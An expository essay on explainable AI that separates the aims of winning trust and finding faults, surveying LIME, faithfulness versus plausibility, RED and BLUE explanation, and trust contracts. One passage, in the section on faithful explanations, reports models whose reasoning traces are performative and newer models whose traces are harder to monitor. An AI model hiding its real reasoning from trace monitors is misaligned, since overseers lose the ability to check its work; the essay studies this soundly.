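# Trust and Safety as Goals of Explainable AI

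## What explainable AI is, and what trust and safety mean in it

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of research that develops ways to explain the outputs of AI systems to the people who use, build or oversee them. In this field, an explanation is information given to a person about why a system gave an output, or why people should accept that output. The two goals of this work are trust, which means making people willing to accept and use a system, and safety, which means finding a system's errors and faults before they cause harm.

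A well-known early experiment served the safety aim. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, a method for explaining the predictions of any classifier. They tried it on a deliberately flawed classifier that they had trained to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. They hand-picked the 20 training pictures so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

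The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had mislabelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. The students then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the patches of each image that had counted towards the label. For the mislabelled husky, those patches were snow. Afterwards, 3 of the 27 trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned snow as something it might be using.

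The sample is small, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge, and these students already knew what a spurious correlation was. The paper also describes no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change. But the explanations lowered unwarranted trust in the system by exposing its fault.

### Why an output is hard to account for

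A programmer can usually trace an ordinary program's result to a rule that somebody wrote. A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, has no such rules. It learns a very large set of numbers, called parameters, from data. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, then a popular image classifier, has about 50 million parameters and uses about 10 billion arithmetic operations to label one picture. Large language models can have thousands of times as many parameters.

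Someone who has the network can see all of this. Gilpin and colleagues point out that a list of every operation and parameter would be a complete explanation, but nobody could follow it. A description short enough to follow leaves out most of the computation, and the reader often can't use it to predict what the system will do on the next input. Anyone who designs an explanation has to choose a point between these extremes.

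Researchers disagree about how much they can learn by studying the inside of a network. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the home page of the company's interpretability research, says of modern language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, takes the opposite view as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes Anthropic's team moving away from fully explaining networks and towards safety work that can pay off within 6 to 18 months. Even if Cammarata is right, a doctor or a loan applicant cannot read through millions of neurons, so somebody must still decide what to show them.

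### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution scores or highlights the parts of the input that influenced the output. When a model predicts that a patient has flu, for instance, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. LIME gets these scores by experiment. It makes thousands of altered copies of the input, with some of the words or image patches missing, and records the model's output for each. Then it fits a much simpler model, normally a weighted sum of a few features, to those results. For an input $x$, it looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

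$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the original model, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how poorly $g$ approximates $f$, $\pi_x$ gives more weight to copies that resemble $x$, and $\Omega$ measures how complicated $g$ is. The weights in $g$ are the explanation. They hold only near $x$, and a feature that matters there may matter little elsewhere.

Other explanations use examples. Someone judging whether a hotel review is genuine might see similar reviews that are known to be fake. A counterfactual is a hypothetical example in which a changed input produces a different output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) describe a bank that tells an applicant it refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and that £45,000 would have been enough. Ideally, a counterfactual changes as little as possible and holds everything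 else constant. Producing one doesn't require looking inside the model. *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) classifies counterfactuals as example-based explanations that differ from ordinary examples by showing how a case would have to change to get another result.

Many counterfactuals are often true at once. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives the example of an applicant who could have qualified either by cutting a debt and building up savings or by finding a job that pays $500 more a week. Which is useful depends on how hard each would be for the applicant, and the model has no information about that.

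Language models have added two kinds of explanation in prose. A rationale gives reasons for an answer in ordinary language, as when a chatbot calls a contract clause unenforceable and adds two sentences on why. A reasoning trace is the intermediate text a model writes before its answer, such as pages of trial calculations before the solution to a geometry problem. Users once got such text by asking a model to think step by step. Developers now train reasoning models, such as the early DeepSeek-R1, to write a trace by default, as *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes. An answer can depend on a trace because the trace comes first, but it cannot depend on a rationale written afterward.

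All of these normally explain a single output. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. To help people judge a whole model, they explain a small, varied set of its predictions. Their example is a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts on Christianity from posts on atheism and was 94% accurate on posts held out from training. The explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message header. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier was 57.3% accurate.

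LIME is a "post hoc" method, which explains a model after it is built. The alternative is a model simple enough to read, such as a credit score that adds up points for five facts about the applicant. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for readable models. Ribeiro and colleagues had defended post hoc explanation in 2016, arguing that readable models can be less accurate or flexible, and that a weighted sum of five to ten features is no use for classifying text. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing. For example, researchers had taken attention weights, which govern how much a network draws on each word of its input, as a readable record of what mattered to its decision, but later experiments cast doubt on that.

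### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Ten students trusted a classifier that was not worthy of trust, so the field needs to distinguish trust from trustworthiness. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) defines trust as a person's attitude towards a system, and trustworthiness as a property of the system that justifies this attitude. Trust is justified when it is based on the system's actual trustworthiness. A person who trusts a system believes that it will do what they expect of it. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) adopts a definition from research on automation in which trust also presupposes uncertainty and vulnerability, meaning that the system might fail and the person would be worse off if it did. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. Researchers can observe reliance directly,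 but they have to ask people about their trust.

Trustworthiness, trust and reliance can each occur without the others. A doctor who dislikes computers, for example, may neither trust nor use an accurate diagnostic program. People may also trust a system without using it. Visser and colleagues cite a 1994 finding that operators left automation unused when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves, so a confident operator may trust a machine and still prefer to work by hand. People also commonly rely on systems they don't trust much. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found that students had little confidence in the accuracy of AI systems but used them readily, because the systems were available at any hour and nobody would see the students' mistakes. The same students believed that teaching assistants would give them accurate answers but often avoided asking for fear of being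 judged. If convenience and privacy drive the reliance, the paper argues, making a system more accurate or explaining it better may do little to reduce overreliance.

Scharowski and colleagues conclude that trust makes reliance more likely but does not determine it, because workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task also affect reliance. An experimenter who measures only trust or only reliance can therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

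Some philosophers would call this reliance rather than trust. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) discusses Annette Baier's 1986 example of neighbours who told the time by Immanuel Kant's regular habits. If Kant had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. By this standard, trust requires someone who could betray us, so we merely rely on an alarm clock or a climbing rope. The definition from automation research requires only an expectation held at some risk, and Visser and colleagues note that research on trust in explainable AI began from that work.

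Whether reliance does any harm depends on the output, which can be right or wrong, while the person can accept it or reject it.

| | The output is right | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person accepts it** | Correct reliance | Overreliance |
| **The person rejects it** | Underreliance | Correct rejection |

The definitions of overreliance and underreliance follow *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments. Designers want calibrated reliance, which many papers call "appropriate reliance", meaning that people rely on the system when it is likely to be right and not when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a system is right 90 times in 100. Someone who accepts every output never underrelies but misses all ten errors, while someone who rejects every output catches the errors but also discards 90 correct answers. *Measuring and mitigating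 overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) stresses that appropriate reliance requires both accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. The paper adds that acceptance is only an approximate sign of reliance, because a person may have reached the same answer independently.

An explanation that only made people more willing to say yes would move cases from the bottom row to the top in both columns. For safety, the right-hand column matters most, along with faults in the model as a whole, like the wolf classifier's, which may not show in any one decision.

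### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what produced the output. It is plausible if readers find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that plausibility also doesn't depend on whether the model was correct, so a wrong answer can come with a convincing explanation.

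Jacovi and Goldberg complain that researchers often conflate plausibility with faithfulness. They give the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, they write, that may be the worst case of all. LIME's explanation of the wolf classifier was faithful enough but implausible. The students spotted the fault because snow is an absurd reason for calling an animal a wolf, and a more sensible-looking explanation would have hidden it.

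Rationales are especially prone to this problem. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which a separate component, trained on human-written explanations, produces the text. This component learns to write what people would write, and nothing ensures that its output reflects the model's computation. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) similarly argued that, for language models that explain their own answers, training and most evaluations favoured plausibility.

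Readers cannot tell by looking at an explanation whether it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if readers understood the model well enough to judge this, they would not need the explanation. Researchers have to test for faithfulness, for instance by deleting the words that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to grade faithfulness by degree, because any explanation shorter than the model loses information.

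Faithfulness also does not determine whether an explanation helps users. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. These highlights would help users by making them doubt the wrong answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides. A faithful explanation can also report bad reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a reasoning trace faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on, and notes that such a trace may still be incorrect.

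Recent measurements give reason for caution about treating a reasoning trace as a direct view of a model's reasoning. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted a model many times from successive points in its trace and counted how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the trace contained two similar remarks about a possible mistake. One raised the chance of reaching the correct final answer from about 52% to about 94%, and the other made no difference. Other language models, asked to pick out the important steps from the text alone, did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score that the noise in the data allowed.

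*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined nine openly available models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and found that they often settled on an answer internally but kept writing as though they were still working it out. Traces from the largest models may also be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's traces harder to monitor than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

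## How researchers have separated the two aims

Explanations already had two uses when most AI programs were expert systems, which reasoned from rules supplied by human specialists. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, wrote that both uses had driven research on explaining these systems. End users were reluctant to accept a system that could not explain its decisions, and developers found it easier to debug and maintain one that could. Mycin, an early medical program, answered the questions "why" and "how" from a record of the rules it had followed, which either a doctor or a programmer could use.

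Wick also described newer research in which explanations followed the record of the system's reasoning less closely. A separate process would reconstruct an explanation afterward, as human experts do when they cannot remember every step. If the system's real strategy was too complicated for the user, this process could justify the answer with a simpler one. Wick welcomed the change, partly because trying to justify a learned rule might reveal exceptions to it. But a developer looking for a faulty rule needs the real record, even though a reconstructed explanation may satisfy a user who only wants a reason to accept the answer.

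### Who benefits from an explanation

*Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017) lists eight purposes that transparency can serve. A developer may want to see how a system works so they can debug it. A user may want a general sense of what the system does, to predict its behavior in new circumstances and come to trust it. The user may also want to know why the system made a particular decision, to check that it worked properly and challenge the decision if it didn't. An expert such as a regulator may need to trace what happened before a self-driving car crashed, or to test a system against safety standards. Society may want to become comfortable with a technology's strengths and limits.

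In these six cases, Weller suggests that explanations broadly benefit society as long as they are faithful. Weller compares faithfulness to the courtroom oath to tell the whole truth, so an explanation that hides important details is unfaithful even if every statement in it is accurate.

The other two purposes serve the deployer, the organisation that owns the system and releases it to users. A deployer may explain a decision to make users comfortable, so that they keep using the system. It may also use an explanation to steer them, as when Amazon gives a reason for recommending a product in the hope that the customer will buy it. Weller sets these two purposes apart because the explanation mainly benefits the deployer rather than the user who reads it, which gives the deployer a motive to manipulate.

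Weller cites a 1978 experiment at a library photocopier to show how little content a soothing explanation may need. Researchers asked to jump the queue to make a few copies. Of the people they asked, 60% agreed when given no reason, 94% when the researchers added "because I'm in a rush", and 93% when they added "because I have to make copies", which gives no information. A deployer might likewise offer an empty explanation just to calm its users. The favour in the experiment was small, though, and a prisoner who has been refused parole has far more reason to notice that an explanation is empty.

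Faithfulness alone does not stop a deployer from steering users, because the deployer can choose among several faithful explanations. For example, a bank that sells savings accounts would profit from telling Rudin's loan applicant about the route that involved saving but not about the better-paid job.

Weller's division differs slightly from the one between trust and safety. Two of the six purposes that Weller considers broadly beneficial, giving users a general sense of the system and making society comfortable with it, are partly about winning trust. Weller objects to seeking trust when it mainly benefits someone other than the person whose trust is wanted. Weller also does not treat explanation as the only way to achieve safety. If self-driving cars passed tests like those for aircraft autopilots and very rarely crashed, it might make sense to allow them on the road before anyone fully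 understood them.

### Describing a model and persuading its users

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive and persuasive strategies by what the maker of an explanation optimises. A descriptive strategy makes the explanation match the model as closely as its format allows. A persuasive strategy gives up some of that match to suit the reader's preferences, knowledge or mental limits.

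Simplification counts as persuasion under this definition. Suppose a researcher fits a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in a prediction, to imitate a neural network. The tree is 40 questions deep, so the researcher cuts off everything below the tenth question to make it readable. This turns a descriptive explanation into a persuasive one. The cut may discard a great deal, because a tree of yes-or-no questions can have more than a trillion endpoints at a depth of 40 but at most 1,024 at a depth of ten.

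Herman worried mainly that tests on human subjects would unintentionally favour persuasive explanations. Studies had found that people better understand and trust models that match their expectations. If researchers score explanations by users' trust or comprehension, an explanation can therefore score well by agreeing with what users already believe, even if the users are mistaken and the explanation is less faithful as a result. Publication then amplifies the effect, because the methods with the best scores get published and other researchers imitate them. The field may never learn which human habits made those methods score well. Herman did not test this experimentally, but presented it as a risk if expectations do shape users' scores.

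One of Herman's two remedies is to separate the steps. Researchers would first build the most faithful explanation they could and measure its accuracy by computer, with no human subjects. Only then would they adapt it to readers, so that they could see how much accuracy the adaptation cost. The other remedy is to write the user's expectations openly into the quantity that the explanation method minimises. Herman gives this term as an example:

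$$C_{user} \sum_{i} \left(y_{user}(x_i) - \hat{y}_{expl}(x_i)\right)^2$$

For each input $x_i$, $y_{user}$ is the output the user expects and $\hat{y}_{expl}$ is the output the explanation predicts. The sum grows as the two diverge. $C_{user}$, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the user tends to trust their own judgement over the explanation. Suppose a doctor expects a risk of 0.2, the explanation predicts 0.6, and $C_{user}$ is 0.5. The penalty for that patient is 0.5 × 0.4², or 0.08, and the method can reduce it by moving the explanation towards the doctor's belief. At $C_{user} = 0$, the doctor's belief has no effect. Including this term in the formula lets researchers see and control how far they tailor the explanation to the user. Herman concedes that finding out what users believe takes substantial resources, and that any human trait missing from the formula would still bias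 the results unnoticed.

However, Herman's idea of persuasion is broader than the trust aim because it also covers simplifications that help engineers. An engineer looking for a fault cannot read a tree with a trillion endpoints, and may find the fault sooner in a shortened version.

Gilpin and colleagues took up Herman's warning a year later and dealt with part of this difficulty. They rate explanations on interpretability, which is how well people can understand them, and completeness, which is how accurately they describe the system. An explanation is more complete if it lets the reader anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. They call it "fundamentally unethical" to simplify a description to increase trust when users cannot understand its limitations, and even worse to optimise it to hide a system's undesirable attributes. By this standard, a designer may shorten the tree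 as long as its readers can tell what the short version leaves out. Gilpin and colleagues also want systems to offer more detail to readers who ask for it, and want researchers to evaluate a method along the whole curve from most interpretable to most complete instead of at a single point.

Their list of ways to evaluate explanations includes asking people whether an explanation seems reasonable and testing whether it exposes a biased model. They give an example of the second using Concept Activation Vectors, a method for finding directions inside a network that correspond to human concepts. Its developers trained several versions of a network on pictures with the class name written across them, varying how often the name was correct. They could establish separately which versions relied on the text instead of the picture, then check whether the method's explanations revealed this. An explanation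 that made a text-reliant network appear to rely on the picture might seem reasonable to people, but it would fail this test.

Gilpin and colleagues keep both aims. They include the ability to gain users' trust in their definition of explainability, and they also require explainable systems to be open to audit.

### Judging tools by the faults they find

In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 works, mostly on methods for studying the internal parts of neural networks, and concluded that interpretability research was largely unproductive. They complained, among other things, that researchers routinely mistook hypotheses for conclusions. For instance, a researcher might generate an image that strongly activates a single neuron, decide that the image looks like a dog, and report that the neuron detects dogs.

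Räuker and colleagues consider this the weakest kind of evidence. A better test is to predict that the neuron responds more strongly to pictures with dogs than to pictures without them, and then check. An even better one is to show that the method helps an engineer do something useful, such as construct an input that makes the network fail or change the network's behaviour predictably. Above all, they want tools that help engineers diagnose and debug models.

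They endorse a practical test of this, in which some people plant flaws in a model and others use the tools to look for them. Each tool is judged by how much it helps. Public competitions could run such tests. Ribeiro and colleagues had run a small one when they trained a classifier to treat snow as a sign of wolves. Because the organisers know the flaw, they don't have to ask whether the searchers found an explanation convincing, and a tool can succeed by making an engineer trust the model less.

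Researchers can only plant flaws they have already thought of, so Räuker and colleagues also ask for tools that uncover failures nobody has anticipated. They suggest tools that generate troublesome inputs for people to inspect. No dataset contains every kind of offensive sentence, for example, but people usually recognise one when they see it. Räuker and colleagues also object to researchers showing only their most successful examples, and want them to try their methods on parts of a network chosen at random or for their difficulty.

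### RED and BLUE explanation

Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, an essay with the subtitle "Explain to Question not to Justify", drew the most explicit line. They argue that vague and incompatible goals are slowing the field down, and they divide it into two cultures. BLUE explanation is oriented towards human values, and its letters come from responsi*b*le models, *l*egal issues, tr*u*st in predictions and *e*thical issues. RED explanation is oriented towards validating models, and stands for *r*esearch on data, *e*xploring models and *d*ebugging them. The colours also come from computer security, where a blue team defends a system and a red team attacks it to find its weaknesses. Biecek and Samek compare the cultures on four points:

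| | RED explanation | BLUE explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Why people produce it** | To research data, and to explore and debug models | For responsible models, legal issues, trust in predictions and ethical issues |
| **When people use it** | Mostly while developers are training the model | Mostly while the model is in use |
| **Who reads it** | Developers, AI researchers and other expert users | Lay users, customers and patients |
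| **What qualities it needs** | Faithful to the model and the data, and possible to act on | Simple and easy to understand |

Their example of an influential RED paper is *Why Should I Trust You?*, the study with the wolves and huskies. They classify it as RED, despite its title, because its explanations exposed a fault.

Biecek and Samek blame some of the field's confusion on five fallacies. One is that explanations must be for users and must increase their trust. This view assumes that all users want to read explanations and can understand them, and it leaves out developers. Biecek and Samek write that even popular methods such as LIME can be very hard to follow without technical knowledge.

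Biecek and Samek dispute the view that a study with users is the ultimate test of an explanation method. They say reviewers often demand such studies with a wide range of participants, which makes it hard to publish tools that only advanced developers would use. Testing a tool meant for expert radiologists on inexperienced medical students may also give a false picture of it. Biecek and Samek would instead judge a method by whether it measurably benefits its intended readers. Herman had a different concern, that human subjects would reward explanations for agreeing with them. Neither objection rules out tests on people. Räuker and colleagues, for example, recommend a test that scores human participants on the planted flaws they find.

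A third fallacy is that every decision has one true explanation, which a method should try to match. In medical imaging, researchers sometimes have an expert outline the tumour in a scan, then grade an explanation by how well its highlighted area overlaps with the outline. But the model may have based its answer on another part of the scan. An accurate explanation would then get a low grade, even though it exposes a problem with the model. Weller had made a similar point using a picture of a beagle, arguing that what a human considers relevant in the image does not show what the system used.

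The remaining two fallacies are that models are either interpretable or not, and that there is a single best explanation method. Biecek and Samek reply that even a model with ten parameters can be hard to analyse, and that developers should combine methods because different methods show different aspects of a model.

"Explain to Question not to Justify" also uses the division to answer Rudin, who urged people to stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions. The paper argues that her criticism applies to BLUE explanations, which can mask or justify the behaviour of a model that may not work. It calls for more RED work on high-stakes models because that work tries to find out whether a model works. This answers the charge that explanations hide a bad model's faults, but it doesn't fully answer Rudin's preference for readable models, since a developer who debugs with an unfaithful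 explanation can still miss the fault.

Biecek and Samek illustrate the two cultures with a hypothetical model that estimates a person's risk of dying from Covid-19 so that officials can decide who gets vaccinated first. The BLUE side consists of patients and doctors, who need to understand the model well enough to trust it. A patient might ask why a neighbour of the same age is ahead in the queue. The RED side consists of people who want to test and correct the model, and to learn from it about a disease that was then new.

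For the RED side, Biecek and Samek show how the predicted risk of death varies with age and the presence of other diseases in several models fitted to the same Covid data. Because models can be about equally accurate and still behave differently, Biecek and Samek recommend comparing them. Agreement suggests that the data support one clear account, and disagreement suggests that they support several. A developer could also use the comparison to choose the model that best fits medical knowledge or discriminates least, but it would be of little use to a patient in the queue.

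Some methods belong to both cultures, and Biecek and Samek suggest calling these "purple". Their main example is SHAP, a feature attribution method that uses a rule from game theory to divide a prediction among the input's features. A developer can use SHAP to check whether a model relies on features it should ignore, and a bank can use it to tell a customer what counted against their application. The calculation is the same, so the colour must depend on how people use the result.

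Biecek and Samek also anticipate the objection that two groups are too few. Many earlier reviews had listed more audiences. They accept that a longer list covers more uses, but argue that people do not easily remember or apply it. They reduced the field to two archetypes to clarify where new research was needed, knowing that some applications would fit neither. That is a reasonable defence of the simplification, but it doesn't show that the four rows of their table belong together, and later work has had difficulty with this point.

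### Aim and audience

Writers who adopted the colours have tended to treat them as labels for audiences. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025), a proposal for governing AI systems, assigns RED explanation to people inside an organisation and BLUE explanation to people outside it. But under this proposal, RED explanation is also meant to supply records for legal review, which outsiders may conduct. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) divides BLUE into two shades for readers with different amounts of expertise, but neither change separates readers' aims from their position or expertise.

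Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) had already argued for that separation in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*. They built a framework that describes people's knowledge independently of their needs, and tried it on 58 papers about interpretability. They judged that almost everyone involved with a model, including machine learning experts, is likely to want to trust it and to know whether it is biased. Finding errors is also a goal for people in different roles. It is usually described in the literature as the developers' job, but people who work where a system is used are often better placed to notice its mistakes, and they suffer the consequences, which developers typically do not.

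Suresh and colleagues use medicine to show why a label such as "user" or "consumer" is too coarse. A doctor and a patient may both fit the label, but the doctor must compare the model's output with clinical expectations and decide how much weight to give it, while the patient needs some confidence that the resulting advice is sound. In interviews they cite, doctors consistently wanted to know an AI tool's specific limitations so they could allow for them. Biecek and Samek's account of BLUE explanation is compatible with this, since they say it should help a person accept *or challenge* a decision. But challenging a decision often means looking for an error, a task their table assigns to RED.

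In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) cite a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used a biased model that came with explanations, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. These clinicians needed explanations that warned them, because a doctor using a model may be the last person able to stop a mistake.

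The link between giving developers explanations and improving safety is also weak. Afroogh and colleagues point out that when machine learning experts find an explanation useful for justifying a model's predictions, rightly or wrongly, they gain confidence in releasing the model. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study with engineers who build news recommendation systems, cites earlier research in which data scientists often over-trusted and misused explanation tools.

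For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. Machine learning engineers were the most common readers of explanations, and they used them to debug models. But some executives wanted explanations to satisfy their organisation's AI principles, and providing them sometimes became a formality. Many organisations also thought it essential that a model's explanations differ as little as possible from an expert's intuition. Such differences can be useful to engineers because they may point to a fault. An organisation that simply tries to eliminate them is rewarding agreement, as Herman feared, and may approve a faulty model whose explanations look familiar.

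Aim and audience therefore vary separately, and together they give four cases:

| | Users and people affected by decisions | Developers and auditors |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust aim** | A shop explains its recommendations so that customers will keep using the service. | A data scientist collects sensible-looking explanations to justify releasing a model. |
| **Safety aim** | A doctor compares the symptoms behind a suggested diagnosis with the patient before acting on it. | An engineer searches a model for a flaw that a colleague has planted in it. |

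BLUE explanation, as Biecek and Samek's table describes it, mostly fits the shop, and RED explanation fits the engineer. The doctor and the data scientist are harder to place. The data scientist belongs to the RED audience but wants reassurance, and a mistake by the data scientist affects everyone who later uses the model.

The doctor belongs to the BLUE audience but has a RED purpose, so needs qualities from both columns. A simple but unfaithful explanation could hide the error, and a faithful one that takes an hour to read would come too late. The computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld go further, arguing that explanations seldom help such a person unless they make the answer easy to check. Räuker and colleagues endorse testing whether engineers can find a planted flaw, but doctors have no such flaw to look for, so this test doesn't show whether an explanation would work for them.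 A test for doctors would have to give them both right and wrong diagnoses under realistic time pressure, and count how many wrong ones they caught and how many right ones they rejected.

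## When an explanation gives good reason to trust

An explanation that helped doctors accept right diagnoses and catch wrong ones would serve both aims at once. Many writers expect good explanations to do this in general, so they see no conflict between winning trust and finding faults. Narayanan and Tan (2023), in *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI*, disagree, but they report that most people find the joint pursuit of explanation and trust uncontroversial. The reasoning behind this view has three premises:

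- An explanation gives its reader an understanding of how the system reaches its outputs.
- A reader with this understanding can tell whether the system is trustworthy.
- People adjust their trust to what they learn about the system.

If all of these hold, explanations will raise trust in systems that deserve it and lower trust in systems that don't. The experiment with wolves and huskies is consistent with this, since far fewer students trusted the classifier after the explanations exposed its fault.

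Writers often mention that an explanation can increase trust but leave out that it can also reduce it. Visser and colleagues point out that an explanation can indicate that a prediction is right or wrong, and that talk of fostering trust covers only right predictions. They find this omission even in the paper on the wolf classifier, which says faithful and intelligible explanations are important for "getting humans to trust and use machine learning effectively".

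A defender could call an explanation good only if it produces the right amount of trust, which would make the conclusion true by definition. Designers could not then tell which explanations were good until they had measured the results, so the premises need testing.

### Trust in a contract

Whether a system deserves trust depends on what people trust it to do. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) define a contract as an expectation, stated or tacit, about how the system will behave, for example that it will predict accurately, keep data private or not discriminate by race. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the system with respect to the contract if they believe it can do so and accept the risk that it will fail. A loan officer might therefore trust a credit-scoring model to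 predict defaults but not to treat all groups fairly. Jacovi and colleagues want developers to state their contracts openly, so that users don't rely on the system for things its developers never promised.

Trust in this sense requires risk. The loan officer takes a risk because an applicant with a good score may still default. Someone who labels easy examples in a laboratory and already knows the answers risks nothing. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that asking such a person whether they trust the model measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

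Trust is justified, or "warranted", when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a user trusts a program because it has a polished interface. Polish may be some sign of quality, since a developer with a large budget may have paid for both the interface and an accurate model. But if somebody secretly made the predictions worse, the user would trust the program as much as before. The user's trust is therefore unjustified, even if the program happens to be accurate.

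Researchers could test how much of people's trust in a system is justified by measuring that trust, changing how trustworthy the system really is, and measuring trust again. They could change the system perhaps by damaging the model or by replacing it with one that is always right. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the trust was justified. Researchers could test explanations in the same way, by adding them to both a sound model and a damaged one. If the explanations raised trust equally in both, the added trust would be unjustified.

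Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, point out that trust can respond to trustworthiness and still be at the wrong level. Suppose a doctor thinks a model is right 99% of the time when its accuracy is 95%. If its accuracy then falls to 60%, and this lowers the doctor's estimate to 90%, the doctor has responded to a real change but still trusts the model far too much. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022), which builds on the idea of contracts, makes calibrated trust the goal, with people avoiding both unjustified trust and unjustified distrust.

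On this view, an explanation can succeed by lowering trust. Jacovi and colleagues revise the usual claim that explainable AI exists to increase trust. They say it exists to make systems more trustworthy, to increase trust in trustworthy systems, or to increase distrust in untrustworthy ones. Their version reconciles the trust aim with the safety aim, but partly by assuming that researchers who write about trust mean justified trust. They concede in a footnote that some organisations may not care whether trust is justified unless regulators make them.

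### Where the argument can fail

Explanations often fail to help their readers understand a model. Rozario and Čevora (2023), in *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for*, discuss a model that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia and highlights the area of lung that counted towards its answer. The highlighting shows a doctor where the evidence was, but not why the model took it as a sign of pneumonia. Rozario and Čevora, who work for a consultancy, also describe users on their own projects who relied on the simple explanation instead of the model, though the explanation was much less accurate. These are anecdotes, but they also cite research in which popular methods gave conflicting explanations of the same model, even on whether a feature counted for or against a prediction. Most developers settled these conflicts by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their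 favourite method.

Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe a more general difficulty. If one program explains another, people need some reason to believe the explaining program, which may be inaccurate or may favour the company that sells the system. A further program could explain that one, but it would raise the same doubt. Durán and Pozzi think people can either continue until they reach a program simple enough to inspect, by which time the chain is too long to be useful, or accept some explanation on faith. People could instead test the explanation for faithfulness, but then their reason to believe it would be that it passed a test, and one could ask why the original system shouldn't earn trust in the same way.

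Readers who understand a system's reasoning must also know what good reasoning would look like. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a small decision tree for a task that calls for expert knowledge, where a layperson can follow every step without knowing whether the steps are sensible. Readers' firm expectations may also be wrong, as Herman feared.

The explanation must also bear on the right contract. Durán and Pozzi describe a report on a model that classified a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income. The classification was surprising because he had $14,000 in capital gains, and only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 had low incomes. The report attributed the result mainly to his education, marital status and relationship, not to his ethnicity or country of origin. This helps a reader who suspected ethnic bias, but it doesn't show whether the classification was correct.

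Sometimes an explanation reveals when to trust a system. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right only half the time but whose errors follow a pattern. Suppose it correctly assesses 80% of salaried loan applicants and 20% of self-employed ones, and the two groups are the same size. A loan officer who learned this from an explanation could use the scores for salaried applicants and ignore the others, although the model had not changed.

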